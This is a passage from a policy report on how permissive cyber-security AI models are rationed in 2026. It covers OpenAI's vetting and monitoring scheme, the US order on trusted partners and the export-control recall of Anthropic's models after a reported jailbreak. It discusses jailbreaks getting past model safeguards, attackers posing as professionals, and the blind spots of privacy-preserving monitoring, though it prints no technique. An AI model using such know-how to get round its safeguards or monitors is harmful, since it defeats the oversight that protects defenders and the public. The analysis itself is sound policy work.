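To begin OpenAI's identity check, an independent researcher who looks for flaws in open-source software must be at least 18, live in a region where OpenAI offers Daybreak and hold an eligible paid plan. She must also turn on stricter account security, with two secure ways of signing in, and register a physical security key. A passkey stored on her phone does not meet the key requirement. OpenAI reviews the result of the check along with the risk, her intended use and the wider benefit of her work. If it approves her for Blue, she must still turn Daybreak on before making a request, because it is off by default.

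An applicant who fails the check may be allowed another attempt. OpenAI warns that its support staff cannot override the decision or give details of the checks. It does not specify which regions it excludes, how it weighs the factors, or whether a record of responsibly disclosed flaws would count in an applicant's favour. A researcher who works under a pseudonym must also reveal her legal identity to OpenAI, which may never explain its decision to her.

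Automated checks can also go wrong on a larger scale. After correcting a technical fault in its verification process, OpenAI removed access from the affected individual accounts and invited their holders to reapply. It apologised and accepted responsibility, but did not guarantee to restore anyone's access. A defender could therefore lose the tool mid-job through no fault of her own.

A hospital's application involves more people and steps, which OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* describes. Any employee can start the application, but an administrator of the hospital's OpenAI account must approve and submit it. Persona, the identity firm, may then ask for a know-your-business check, the corporate counterpart of KYC. OpenAI also checks the hospital's eligibility and suitability itself before confirming which tier and products the hospital can use.

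After approval, the administrator still has to switch on access for particular staff or for one internal software project, then test it with a harmless request. OpenAI advises starting with a narrow task, such as one collection of code or one set of alerts, and keeping people in charge of serious findings and repairs.

If the hospital wants its own team to simulate an attack, it needs Red, and the administrator must ask an OpenAI account representative about it. A small hospital may not have a representative. Staff must also log in through the hospital's central login system (single sign-on) so that an administrator can cut off anyone who leaves. The guide does not specify what makes an organisation suitable, how long the review takes or how the hospital could contest a refusal.

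### Who gets the permissive models first

OpenAI has tried each permissive model with a small group it chose. The first users of GPT-5.4-Cyber were vetted, and GPT-6 Cyber went to a small handful of approved customers, according to Shao (2026) in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm*. Even the general-purpose GPT-5.6 began with a few trusted partners in June, at the request of the US government, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026).

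In April OpenAI named 17 companies that had joined the effort, five of which were also on Anthropic's launch list. Eight of the 17 were banks or other financial firms, so the effort served that sector better than Glasswing did at its launch. The action plan gave priority to companies whose work can protect thousands or millions of other users, which is nearly the reasoning Anthropic used.

A staged release is defensible because a developer can learn from a small group how people use a model and where its safeguards fail, then admit more users. OpenAI has since widened access for organisations. Every Red customer can now use GPT-5.6-Cyber on its own systems, and in early November the company promised all of them GPT-6 Cyber over the following weeks. But it has narrowed access for individuals. In August OpenAI described both tiers as available to approved individuals, but by late November they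 could no longer apply for Red, although some may hold it as an exception. Skilled researchers without an employer therefore have no published way to get access to the models built for their kind of work.

Because OpenAI alone controls the programme, it can also change the terms for everyone at once. In late October it began telling members that it would use data from Blue sessions on personal accounts "to improve our models", even if users had chosen not to share it. Members had no formal say in the rule, but researchers objected that their work could train a competitor to their own businesses. Johnson reported that after the complaints, Fouad Matin of OpenAI quickly clarified that members could still opt out of training and that the company would use the data only to prevent abuse.

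Competition limits this power somewhat. Google now gives vetted defenders its Gemini 4 Argon model without cyber guardrails through its Fairwind Program, so applicants OpenAI rejects can apply there or to Anthropic. Yet all these companies that control access are also sellers. Shao noted that OpenAI had hired a chief revenue officer from the security software industry and treats security as a way to increase business sales. Under OpenAI's rules, a purchase alone cannot guarantee access, but outsiders cannot check how closely reviewers follow this rule when a large customer applies.

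### What an identity check cannot prove

Verifying identity establishes who holds an account, but not what they intend to do with it. Anthropic reported in November 2025 that attackers had posed as security professionals to get help from its model. An identity check makes this harder because attackers can no longer simply claim to be professionals in a chat, and it gives investigators a name to trace. It does little to stop a real security consultant who takes criminal work, or an attacker with valid identity documents in a country that will not prosecute.

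Permission is just as hard to verify. Users must confirm that they own, operate or have authority to test the systems they work on, but the model cannot inspect the contract between a tester and a client. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Cyber to stay within the limits its user sets. This reduces the risk of the model entering someone else's network, but it does not help when the user lies about the limits. OpenAI has therefore added monitoring and made the model check in with the company more often on high-risk requests.

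Stolen accounts are easier to deal with. An attacker who tricks a researcher into entering a password and a texted code on a fake page can immediately use both to log in as the researcher. A hardware security key prevents this because its secret never leaves the device and it works only with the genuine site. OpenAI gave existing individual users until 1 October to register one. For GPT-6 Cyber, requests from outside the list of permitted network addresses also fail, which makes a copied access key much less useful. Insiders can still lend or sell their access, and the market for resold accounts gives them an incentive to do so.

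Monitoring is the main defence against a verified user with bad intentions, and it depends on what OpenAI can see. Under zero data retention, OpenAI keeps no record of a business customer's prompts or the model's answers once it has processed a request. Hospitals and banks want this because they handle confidential records. Automated systems can still screen each request, but they cannot connect it with earlier ones. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) acknowledged that attackers can disguise threats as routine research, and that the pattern may appear only across several exchanges.

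According to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026), Anthropic expected customers to dislike its 30-day data retention rule and saw a real risk to its business, but called retention essential for catching attacks spread over several requests. OpenAI instead developed Private Safety Processing, which it previewed in August. The customer's data stays on the customer's computers, or on OpenAI's in a form only the customer can decrypt. Automated systems look for suspicious patterns across related requests and send OpenAI the category and severity of any warning, but not the text of the requests.

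This protects patient records, and OpenAI now generally requires it when customers connect their own software to GPT-6 Cyber with zero data retention. However, the customer holds the evidence and decides whether to share it. An honest hospital can show its records to clear up a false alarm, but a customer that is itself the attacker has every reason to refuse. OpenAI can still suspend the account based on the warning, but it has to decide without reading the exchange, which makes it more likely to suspend an honest customer or leave an attacker's account open.

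Individuals don't get this privacy because zero data retention never covered OpenAI's consumer plans, as The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* pointed out. OpenAI can therefore see more of what individual researchers do with Blue than of what some large companies do with Red, even though the companies have the more dangerous models.

In April OpenAI warned that it might limit permissive models on third-party platforms, where it knows less about the user, the setting and the purpose. Four months later OpenAI's *Daybreak models are now available on AWS* (2026) announced both tiers on Amazon's Bedrock service. Customers there still need OpenAI's approval, and OpenAI's help page lists only the GPT-5.6 generation for them, so OpenAI has kept its newest security model on its own systems for now.

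### Defenders who qualify but lack staff

A water utility may qualify for Blue but never use it because nobody there has time to run a model or act on its findings. In its April plan, OpenAI recognised that many smaller hospitals, school districts and utilities could not operate these models themselves, and proposed to reach them through security vendors, managed-service firms and public programmes. OpenAI's *A call for collective action on cyber defense*, an August open letter supported by more than 150 organisations, asked AI companies and governments to provide money and hands-on help as well as tools.

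The first intermediaries were security vendors. In June OpenAI let approved vendors put its models into products and services for their customers, as Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026) reported. By August the partners included Accenture, IBM, Capgemini, Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike, according to OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026). The partner keeps access to the models, works within limits agreed with the customer, and gives the customer the findings and help with repairs. By September partners had announced more than 35 products and services.

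Like Anthropic's vendor scheme, this suits a utility with one engineer but leaves it dependent on a supplier that the developer selected. Many small utilities rely instead on a local contractor who serves several of them. Ordinary Daybreak approval doesn't cover security services sold to others, so that contractor would have to join the partner programme, whose members include some of the world's largest consultancies.

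Money is the other obstacle. In February OpenAI offered $10 million in credits. On 3 September it committed $1 billion in subsidised Daybreak access, which it hoped defenders would use within six months. The commitment gives priority to American water and electricity operators, state and local governments, smaller banks, non-profit organisations and open-source maintainers. Because the sum consists largely of access to OpenAI's own products, it costs the company less than a cash grant of the same size would, and defenders cannot use it to hire another engineer.

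OpenAI promised some human help. It began a pilot with the Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center, which provides threat information and other defences to thousands of American public bodies. An initial group of public-sector and water defenders would get training and help deciding which findings matter and arranging repairs. OpenAI also held a meeting for utilities from 40 states and the District of Columbia that together serve more than half of the US population. Their attendance shows interest, but many may not yet have used a model to fix anything.

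By about November, defenders could register their interest in the subsidy on OpenAI's *Daybreak* page, which did not report how much of the $1 billion they had used. The clearest results come from Patch the Planet, an open-source project that OpenAI runs with the security firm Trail of Bits. Across 65 software projects, it had produced 1,885 findings and 661 patches, and maintainers had accepted 458 of the patches, or about seven in ten. Experts check the findings and test the patches before a maintainer sees them. The acceptance rate is much higher than the repair rate for Glasswing's early reports to maintainers, though Glasswing's figures counted flaws reported rather than patches offered, and maintainers had had less time to respond. The result suggests that more time from reviewers, who are scarce, may improve open-source security more than approving more accounts would.

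Defenders outside the United States have received less. Britain's AISI got GPT-5.4-Cyber in April to evaluate its abilities and safeguards, not to protect British systems. The action plan promised wider access "over time" through trusted democratic allies. In September, OpenAI planned to extend its subsidy scheme to partner countries within weeks, but OpenAI did not name the countries or say what share of the $1 billion they would get. A foreign utility in a region that Daybreak covers could apply for Blue, but it was not assured of the subsidy or hands-on help that OpenAI was already offering to American utilities.

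## The US government's role in choosing trusted partners

The US government has helped decide who gets Anthropic's and OpenAI's restricted models. In late April 2026 the White House told Anthropic that it opposed giving Claude Mythos Preview to about 70 more organisations, which would have brought the total to about 120. About five weeks later President Trump signed an executive order that gave the government an ongoing role in these decisions. By August officials had written the rules for that role but declined to publish them.

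### The April objection

AFP's *White House against Anthropic expanding Mythos model access*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that the White House opposed the expansion because it had security concerns about a larger group of users. The White House also doubted that Anthropic had enough computing power to serve them without hindering the government's own use of the model.

Recent events supported the first concern. Earlier the same week, Anthropic had said it was investigating how members of a private online forum gained access to Mythos, so it had little basis for claiming full control over existing access. The second concern reflected the government's own interest as a customer. The National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive systems, was already using Mythos, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes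 Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*. Every new partner would compete with the NSA for the same computing capacity.

An Anthropic spokesperson denied that there was a shortage, saying "Compute is not a constraint" in a statement quoted in Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem*. The spokesperson added that the company was in "collaborative conversations" with the government about bringing in more parties. The Next Web, however, reported that Anthropic was considering a new round of fundraising partly to pay for running Mythos at scale. Both accounts may be right, since Anthropic could have enough compute for 70 more customers but not for the hundreds of thousands it hopes to reach.

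The government and Anthropic were also fighting in court. In February Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, after Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label usually reserved for foreign adversaries. The dispute began when Anthropic refused to let the military use Claude for autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance. By April the White House was looking for a way to bring the company back, because agencies wanted Mythos. The government was therefore Anthropic's opponent, customer and informal regulator in the same month, and outsiders could not tell which of these interests motivated its objection.

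Press accounts describe a disagreement, not a legal order. Even so, Anthropic announced no new group until 2 June, when it added about 150 organisations, more than twice as many as in the expansion the White House had opposed. Anthropic credited "several weeks of close collaboration" with the government, existing partners, the security industry and open-source maintainers. Reuters' *Anthropic Mythos access to quadruple to about 200 Glasswing partners* (2026) adds that the new members included government organisations, which may have made the plan more appealing to officials. Requiring every new member to pass a security check would have partly addressed the first concern. Neither account explains what changed officials' minds, or whether they removed or added any names.

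### What the order of 2 June says

Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on the day Anthropic announced its expansion. The short order leaves most of the detail to a framework that agencies had 60 days to design with AI developers.

Under the order, a developer can ask the government whether a model it is working on counts as a covered frontier model. Officials then benchmark the model's cyber capabilities and compare the result with a threshold. The benchmarking process is classified, and agencies share their assessments with developers and researchers only "as appropriate". If the model is covered, the developer can give the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners". The developer and the government select those partners together to promote secure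 innovation and protect critical infrastructure.

An earlier draft of the executive order reportedly gave the government 90 days. The law firm A&O Shearman's *White House issues executive order on AI and cybersecurity* describes the cut to 30 days as the most significant change and as a compromise between officials worried about national security and those opposed to regulation.

The 30 days end when the partners get the model, which may be long before the public does. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State*, the fullest critique of the order, points out that the order never defines a trusted partner. The order also sets no limit on how long the partners' early access lasts, and no terms on which anyone else may use the model. Under the order, a covered model could stay with the government and a few companies indefinitely. This is unlikely because developers need to sell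 their models, but the order would allow a delay of some months.

Several agencies share the work:

| Body | Its part under the order |
|---|---|
| NSA, part of the Department of War (formerly Defense) | Helps design the benchmark and framework; its director decides which models are covered |
| Treasury | Helps design the benchmark and framework; forms a clearinghouse to coordinate the search for flaws and the distribution of patches |
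| Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of Homeland Security | Helps design the benchmark and framework; issues directives to civilian agencies; helps local authorities and infrastructure operators get security tools |
| National Cyber Director, in the White House | Advises on the benchmark, the framework and each decision about a model |
| National Institute of Standards and Technology, part of Commerce | Advises on the benchmark and framework |
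| Office of Management and Budget | Looks for grant money for developers of AI that detects vulnerabilities |

The order has "the Federal Government" select partners but does not name an agency, so a utility could not tell from the order where to apply.

The most promising part of the order for small defenders is CISA's task of helping rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered frontier models "where appropriate". Both companies' early lists mostly left out such organisations. But the order provides no new money for this and leaves CISA to decide when access is appropriate.

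The order states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for releasing a model. The administration had briefly considered licensing the most powerful models, according to *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* from CSIS, a Washington think tank. Just Security argues that the administration could not lawfully have imposed a licence without a basis in statute. The order also states that it creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government, so a defender whom officials keep off a list can't use the order to challenge them in court.

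### A trial before the rules existed

The government was helping to choose users for a new model within four weeks, well before the framework was ready. On 26 June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol to about 20 partners with Washington's approval (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 Sol to 20 government-approved partners in restricted preview*). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, reportedly told staff that the government would be "approving access customer by customer" (McNeal, 2026, *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns*, citing The Information).

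OpenAI described this more mildly in public. It wrote that it was starting with a small group at the government's request and had shared the partners' participation with officials. Sharing a list is quite different from seeking approval for each name on it. If Altman's account is accurate, officials could veto individual customers, a stronger role than the joint selection in the order.

The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation carried out the evaluation, and the model's coding and biology abilities drew scrutiny along with its cyber skills, according to Quartz (2026). The order had given Commerce only an advisory role and covered only cyber capabilities, so the first trial departed from it on both points and, by Altman's account, in how users were chosen.

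*OpenAI wins US clearance for a broad GPT-5.6 rollout* (Stan, 2026) reports that Commerce had cleared a wide release by 8 July. A two-week delay does little harm to most defenders. OpenAI still objected to making this kind of government process the "long-term default", because it keeps the best tools from cyber defenders and others. The company went along with it as the quickest way to a broad release. That is a fair description of the bargain, and it shows how little a developer gains by refusing such a request.

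### The August framework

On 3 August a White House official said that agencies had finished the framework by the deadline. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The next day officials reviewed the text with staff from those three companies and from Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and others. The White House did not plan to publish the framework, although the order classifies only the benchmark. The official told Axios that the White House did not have to show a document to everyone just because it was unclassified.

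People briefed on the meeting described parts of the text to reporters. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework defines a covered frontier model as a closed-source model (one whose developer keeps its files private) with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks. It does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". During the review, developers must keep the model in a high-security environment and log everyone who uses it, and employees have only limited access. Officials from several agencies carry out the review and encouraged companies to submit models close to release instead of early versions.

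Even these leaks did not reveal who the trusted partners were or how officials would choose them. It was also unclear whether foreign governments could qualify, and the European Union declined to comment to Axios (*White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*, 2026). The White House had not put one person or department in charge. Gao (2026), in *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*, reported that National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick were leading the work together.

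Secrecy about the benchmark is easy to defend. If developers knew the exact tests, they could train a model to score just below the threshold, and a foreign government could learn which skills American officials fear most. These reasons don't apply to a rule about which hospitals or banks qualify as partners, because reading it wouldn't teach applicants anything about how to attack a computer.

Pressure on the White House to publish its AI review framework grew over the summer. Five Democratic senators asked the White House for the criteria it uses to evaluate models. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reported that a coalition of groups from the left and right called for the framework's release in September. CBS News found on 10 September that the White House had still not released it. By then companies were competing for a place on the whitelist without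 knowing the rules. Membership may be "one of the hottest tickets in corporate America", according to The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist*.

Anthropic has since included joint selection with the US government in the top tier of its October application scheme. Applicants for that tier can read Anthropic's requirements but not the government's criteria.

### Open-weight models are exempt

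The White House's AI vetting policy would not apply to open-source or open-weight models, according to three people familiar with it cited in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026). Axios' sources added that the framework includes explicit language against interpreting it as a restriction on open models after their release. Gao reported that the president's advisers told companies the exemption was the position for now.

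Open-weight models are exempt partly because officials cannot select partners for a model once anyone can download it. Officials could still test such a model before its release, when testing would be most useful because the developer cannot recall the files afterwards. The exemption therefore also owes something to politics. Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia had campaigned against early restrictions on open models, arguing that these models increase competition and help defenders.

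Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, noted that the exemption means the scheme does not cover the models that worry Washington most, the open-weight releases from Chinese developers such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. Chinese companies would probably not have joined a voluntary American scheme anyway, so this gap is smaller than it seems. The exemption's effect on American developers is harder to judge. Those that publish their models avoid a month of review, but some fear that customers will prefer closed models that appear to have government approval. Companies working with open weights did not know whether they could submit a model voluntarily.

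For defenders, the exemption means the government helps choose who gets early access to a closed model but has no plan for when an open model becomes equally capable.

### What a government can bring to the choice

A government knows things about attackers that a company does not. The NSA might learn from intercepted messages that a foreign intelligence service is preparing to attack water systems in a particular region, or that an applicant whose paperwork is in order is a front. Anthropic and OpenAI see mainly what happens on their own services and what their partners tell them. While access is scarce, the government could use this knowledge to direct access to the defenders in most immediate danger, who may not be those with the most users. CyberScoop reported that Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat and otherwise a sharp critic of the administration's record on AI, praised the decision to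 put the NSA in charge of classified testing.

Public authorities also have to deal with the consequences when a hospital or power company fails. Treasury already works with banks, and CISA with utilities and local governments, so they have contacts at organizations that an AI company's sales staff may never reach. Partners in rival programmes may scan the same open-source project and send its volunteers the same reports, which neither Anthropic nor OpenAI can prevent alone. If Treasury's clearinghouse works as planned in the order, it would divide up the scanning and decide which repairs come first.

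The government also has stronger enforcement powers. A company can close the account of a user it catches misusing its model, but only the government can search premises or bring charges. The order directs the Attorney General to prioritize cases in which someone uses AI to break into computers. These cases fall under existing laws, so the order changes prosecutors' priorities but doesn't make anything newly illegal.

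Yoshua Bengio's main complaint about Anthropic's list concerned who has the right to decide. Voters did not choose the executives of AI companies and cannot remove them. Both leading companies partly accept this point. According to Just Security, an OpenAI executive who wanted mandatory evaluations told Politico that no single lab should decide unilaterally. Anthropic supports giving the government power to block high-risk models, according to Gao.

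Policy analysts who spoke to The Register on the day of the signing were also fairly positive about the order as a whole. Vigliarolo (2026) reported in *Trump's AI E-(I)-O could let feds pick winners and losers* that they all thought some sort of rule was better than none. Neil Chilson, a former chief technologist at the Federal Trade Commission, preferred the order to the "current informal approach". In the April objection, for example, a company had to negotiate with officials who had published no rule, and the public learned of it from anonymous sources.

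### Favour, secrecy and pressure

The same analysts were uneasy about the government's role in choosing partners. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warned that the government could use so much discretion against companies "that have any sort of conflict with the administration". Chilson feared that officials could use the gaps in the order to favor some companies over others, or give short-term security concerns too much weight. Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, welcomed the voluntary design but had concerns about the trusted partners.

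The administration's treatment of Anthropic gives mixed evidence on whether political favour would influence its choice of partners. The February ban shows that it was willing to punish an AI company over a dispute about contract terms. But it later worked with the company on an expansion larger than the one it had opposed, and its agencies were keen to use the product. Political favour is a worry even without a proven case, because a secret list would hide any refusal made for political reasons. For example, a bank whose chief executive had criticised the president could not prove that officials passed it over for that reason.

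Lobbying is a more immediate problem. Because the order contains no selection criteria, A&O Shearman advised infrastructure companies to consider approaching the agencies early to "position themselves for trusted-partner designation". Just Security sees signs of a patronage relationship in this advice. The advice is sensible for a client that can afford a Washington law firm, but a town water utility cannot follow it and is at the same disadvantage as when companies were lobbying Anthropic in spring.

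Typical defenders did not write the rules either. The order directs agencies to design the framework with AI developers and mentions no one else. Three of the largest developers saw a draft, while companies not invited to the August meeting did not know what it said. "If only tech companies know what's in the rulebook, it doesn't work," wrote Americans for Responsible Innovation, a Washington non-profit, in a post that Nolan quoted.

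When a developer and the government choose trusted partners jointly, the developer could resist politically motivated choices and officials could resist commercial ones. This can guard against favouritism only if each side is willing to disagree and outsiders can see when it does. If neither side objects publicly, the developer may tell a rejected defender that the government had concerns, while the government says the developer made the decision.

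Government involvement can also concentrate control more than a company's own list does. If the same officials help select partners for Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, one unfavourable judgement may count against a hospital at all three companies.

The NSA has a conflict of interest. It protects American systems, but it also breaks into foreign ones to gather intelligence, and unrepaired flaws can be useful for that. Under the order, it could have access to a model that finds flaws up to 30 days before the makers of the affected software do. The framework should limit how the government may use a model during this period, but while it remains unpublished, outsiders cannot tell whether those limits rule out collecting flaws for espionage. Representative Lori Trahan, who co-sponsored a bill to give oversight to civilians, said in a statement quoted by Nolan that AI governance belongs in an agency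 "where it can be seen and questioned".

This secrecy weakens the best argument for a state role, which is that the public can hold a government to account. The criteria are unpublished, there is no public list, and the order includes no right of appeal, so voters, courts and legislators have little basis for judging or challenging the government's choices. An applicant can now learn more about why it might fail from the application rules of Anthropic, a private company, than from the government.

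Several lawyers and policy analysts doubted that the arrangement was voluntary in practice. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) thought the review periods and the partner tier could become de facto requirements, and A&O Shearman said staying out could damage a company's reputation and bring security scrutiny. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, which favours free markets, called the arrangement a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime". Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told Gao that companies cannot realistically refuse once the White House decides that a model threatens national security.

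According to Just Security, leading developers may also take part because they want a scheme that gives them the state's endorsement and a say in rules that smaller competitors must guess at. OpenAI's complaints about the GPT-5.6 preview suggest that this is only part of the explanation, since the company clearly wanted to sell the model sooner. But a developer can dislike a particular delay and still prefer a process it helped design to a law that Congress writes.

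At the end of September the administration again chose voluntary measures. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a joint commitment to independent audits and stronger internal controls. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* described the commitment as a continuation of self-regulation. The June order's ban on mandatory licensing therefore still matters, because the order contains no penalty for a developer that declines to submit a model. But the government can apply pressure in other ways, including through federal contracts and export controls, and it used export controls against Anthropic ten days after Trump signed the order.

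## The export-control order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 for the public and Claude Mythos 5, the same model with its cyber safeguards lifted, for a few Glasswing partners. On 12 June the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop giving foreigners access to both models, and by that night no customer anywhere could use them. The order is the clearest case so far of a government taking a restricted model away from defenders who already had it.

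### From launch to shutdown

Anthropic had told the government several times about the planned launch, and officials did not object, according to a source close to the company in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). On the evening of 11 June, Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, told officials that its researchers had found a way past some of Fable's safeguards. At least five other companies also called. Amazon was responding to the administration's request for feedback, a person familiar with its discussions said in Politico's *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026).

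Officials and people close to Anthropic gave conflicting accounts of the next day. Officials told Politico that they had begged Anthropic for hours to withdraw Fable voluntarily, and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked for more time and information but promised nothing. People close to Anthropic described a call at about 1 p.m. that gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down but no details of the threat. A letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 5:21 p.m., and users had lost access to Fable by about 10 p.m.

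| From | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | The public | A small number of Glasswing partners |
| Night of 12 June | No customers | No customers |
| 26 June | No customers | About 100 US organisations that the government had cleared |
| 1 July | The public, worldwide | The cleared organisations, while Anthropic sought approval for other partners |

The government needed about a day to act on Amazon's report and another 18 to lift the controls.

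### How serving a customer can count as an export

An export control requires a company to get a licence before it sends certain goods, software or technical knowledge abroad. The Commerce Department runs the American system for dual-use items. The rules also apply within the United States, because foreign visitors can take technical knowledge home with them. If an American firm gives controlled technical plans to a French engineer visiting Ohio, the law can treat this as an export to France, known as a "deemed export".

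Commerce usually sets these rules in public, but it can also send a company an "is informed" letter, a confidential notice that immediately requires the company to have a licence for a particular kind of transaction. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) says Commerce had often used such letters to stop sales of chips and chip-making equipment to specific Chinese buyers, but calls the breadth of the Anthropic order unprecedented.

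Lutnick told Anthropic to get a licence before exporting either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to a copy of his letter described in NewsTimes' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Foreign persons broadly include organisations incorporated abroad and anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident. The order therefore covered a bank in Toronto, an Indian student in Boston and some of Anthropic's own engineers. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restriction was necessary.

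Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, as it later wrote in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). An email address and a payment card do not show citizenship, so the only sure way to comply immediately was to cut off all users.

Lutnick apparently intended this. When Amodei told him that the order meant Anthropic could not make the model available, Lutnick replied, "That's the point," according to Wall Street Journal reporting quoted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *The Once And Future Fable #3*. The administration had no statute for recalling an AI model, so it used one that deals with foreigners.

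It is doubtful that the statute reaches that far. When someone sends Fable a question, the model's weights (the numbers that make it up) stay on Anthropic's servers, and the user receives only an answer. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that Commerce had classed cloud computing as a service outside its export rules. The regulation Lutnick cited also concerns military-intelligence uses in a defined set of countries, including China and Russia, but his order covered people from every country. Commerce could reply that foreign laboratories can copy a model's abilities by training their own models on enough of its answers. The essay finds this argument weak because the rules do not treat the possibility of extracting a technology as a release of it.

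Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, thought the legal framework was at least plausible because some of a model's answers, such as help with a cyberattack, might count as controlled technology. But he noted that export law had not traditionally covered remote access, so the House had passed a bill in January to extend it. Anthropic obeyed the order and negotiated, while a customer, Legion LegalTech, sued on 23 June to have it set aside.

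### What the reported jailbreak showed

David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead adviser on AI, publicly gave the government's side. He wrote that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had bypassed the barrier between Fable and the unrestricted model, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Officials told Politico that they had consulted the NSA about Amazon's findings and felt they had "proof". Some Democrats shared their concern. Senator Mark Kelly said he agreed with the administration, according to the law firm Steptoe.

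Anthropic answered that night in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It had seen a demonstration in which the technique exposed a few minor, previously known flaws, and said that other public models could find them without a jailbreak. Anthropic tested this claim more fully over the next two weeks, and less capable models, including GPT-5.5 and the Chinese Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. Fable had also produced code showing how to exploit one of them, and all eight of the other models Anthropic tried could do the same, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5.

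The company ran these tests itself, but an outsider reached a similar view. Anthropic showed Amazon's report to Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and helped the Pentagon start paying outsiders to report flaws. She concluded that the researchers had received only the kind of help defenders ordinarily need. Anthropic chose her, so she was not a neutral reviewer, but Mowshowitz had seen nobody claim that her account of the report was wrong.

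Supporters of the order could reasonably reply that a safeguard that fails on an easy task may also fail on a dangerous one, so officials did not have to wait for a disaster. But that argument needs evidence that people using the technique could get help from Fable that weaker models could not give. Nobody in the government has published such evidence.

On launch day, the red-team lead at Britain's AISI reported more worrying findings. He said that he and a colleague had got malicious answers from Fable within hours, and after two more days had sometimes got it to carry out several harmful steps in a row. The Stack, which reported the findings, could not tell whether they had influenced the order.

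Officials may also have acted partly on a suspicion that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos (Albergotti, *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, 2026). The White House said it had first threatened export controls a couple of weeks earlier, over access by a foreign organisation with ties to the Chinese Communist Party (Axios, *They screwed us*, 2026). Anthropic said that nobody had raised Chinese access during the June talks about the jailbreak. The suspicion would help explain why the order included Mythos 5, whose users didn't need a jailbreak because Anthropic had already lifted the cyber safeguards for them, although the obvious remedy for doubts about one partner is to remove that partner.

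### Getting the models back

Anthropic's technical staff met Commerce Department officials on 15 June. Wingrove and Metz (2026) report in *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* that Tom Brown, an Anthropic co-founder, later met Lutnick, while Amodei kept a lower profile to reduce friction.

Mythos 5 became available again before Fable 5. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that on 26 June Lutnick removed the licence requirement for organisations on a list attached to his letter. He reserved the right to change the list "at any time". For a few days, the government therefore decided which defenders could use a company's model. The only published indication of its criteria was that Commerce had assessed "diversion risks", the danger that access would pass to someone else.

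To restore access to Fable, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. The classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging. Moussouris had warned that any fix would make the model less useful to defenders. Anthropic wrote that researchers at Commerce's own Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If the old safeguards were that strong, it is hard to see why a worldwide recall was justified.

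The settlement covered much more than the classifier. When Lutnick lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, he cited three commitments by Anthropic: to look for and fix security risks, to work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. He could reimpose the controls if the company broke these commitments or circumstances changed, according to DW. Anthropic also promised officials early access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, computing power for government testing, and its reports on attackers before publication.

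Anthropic also began work with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners on a common scale for rating the severity of jailbreaks. The draft measures how far a technique takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort it requires and how easily others could obtain it. By Anthropic's tests, Amazon's finding would have scored very low on the first measure. With an agreed scale, both sides could have disputed something specific on 12 June, when one person familiar with the government's thinking complained of the company's "lack of seriousness".

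### What sudden withdrawal cost defenders

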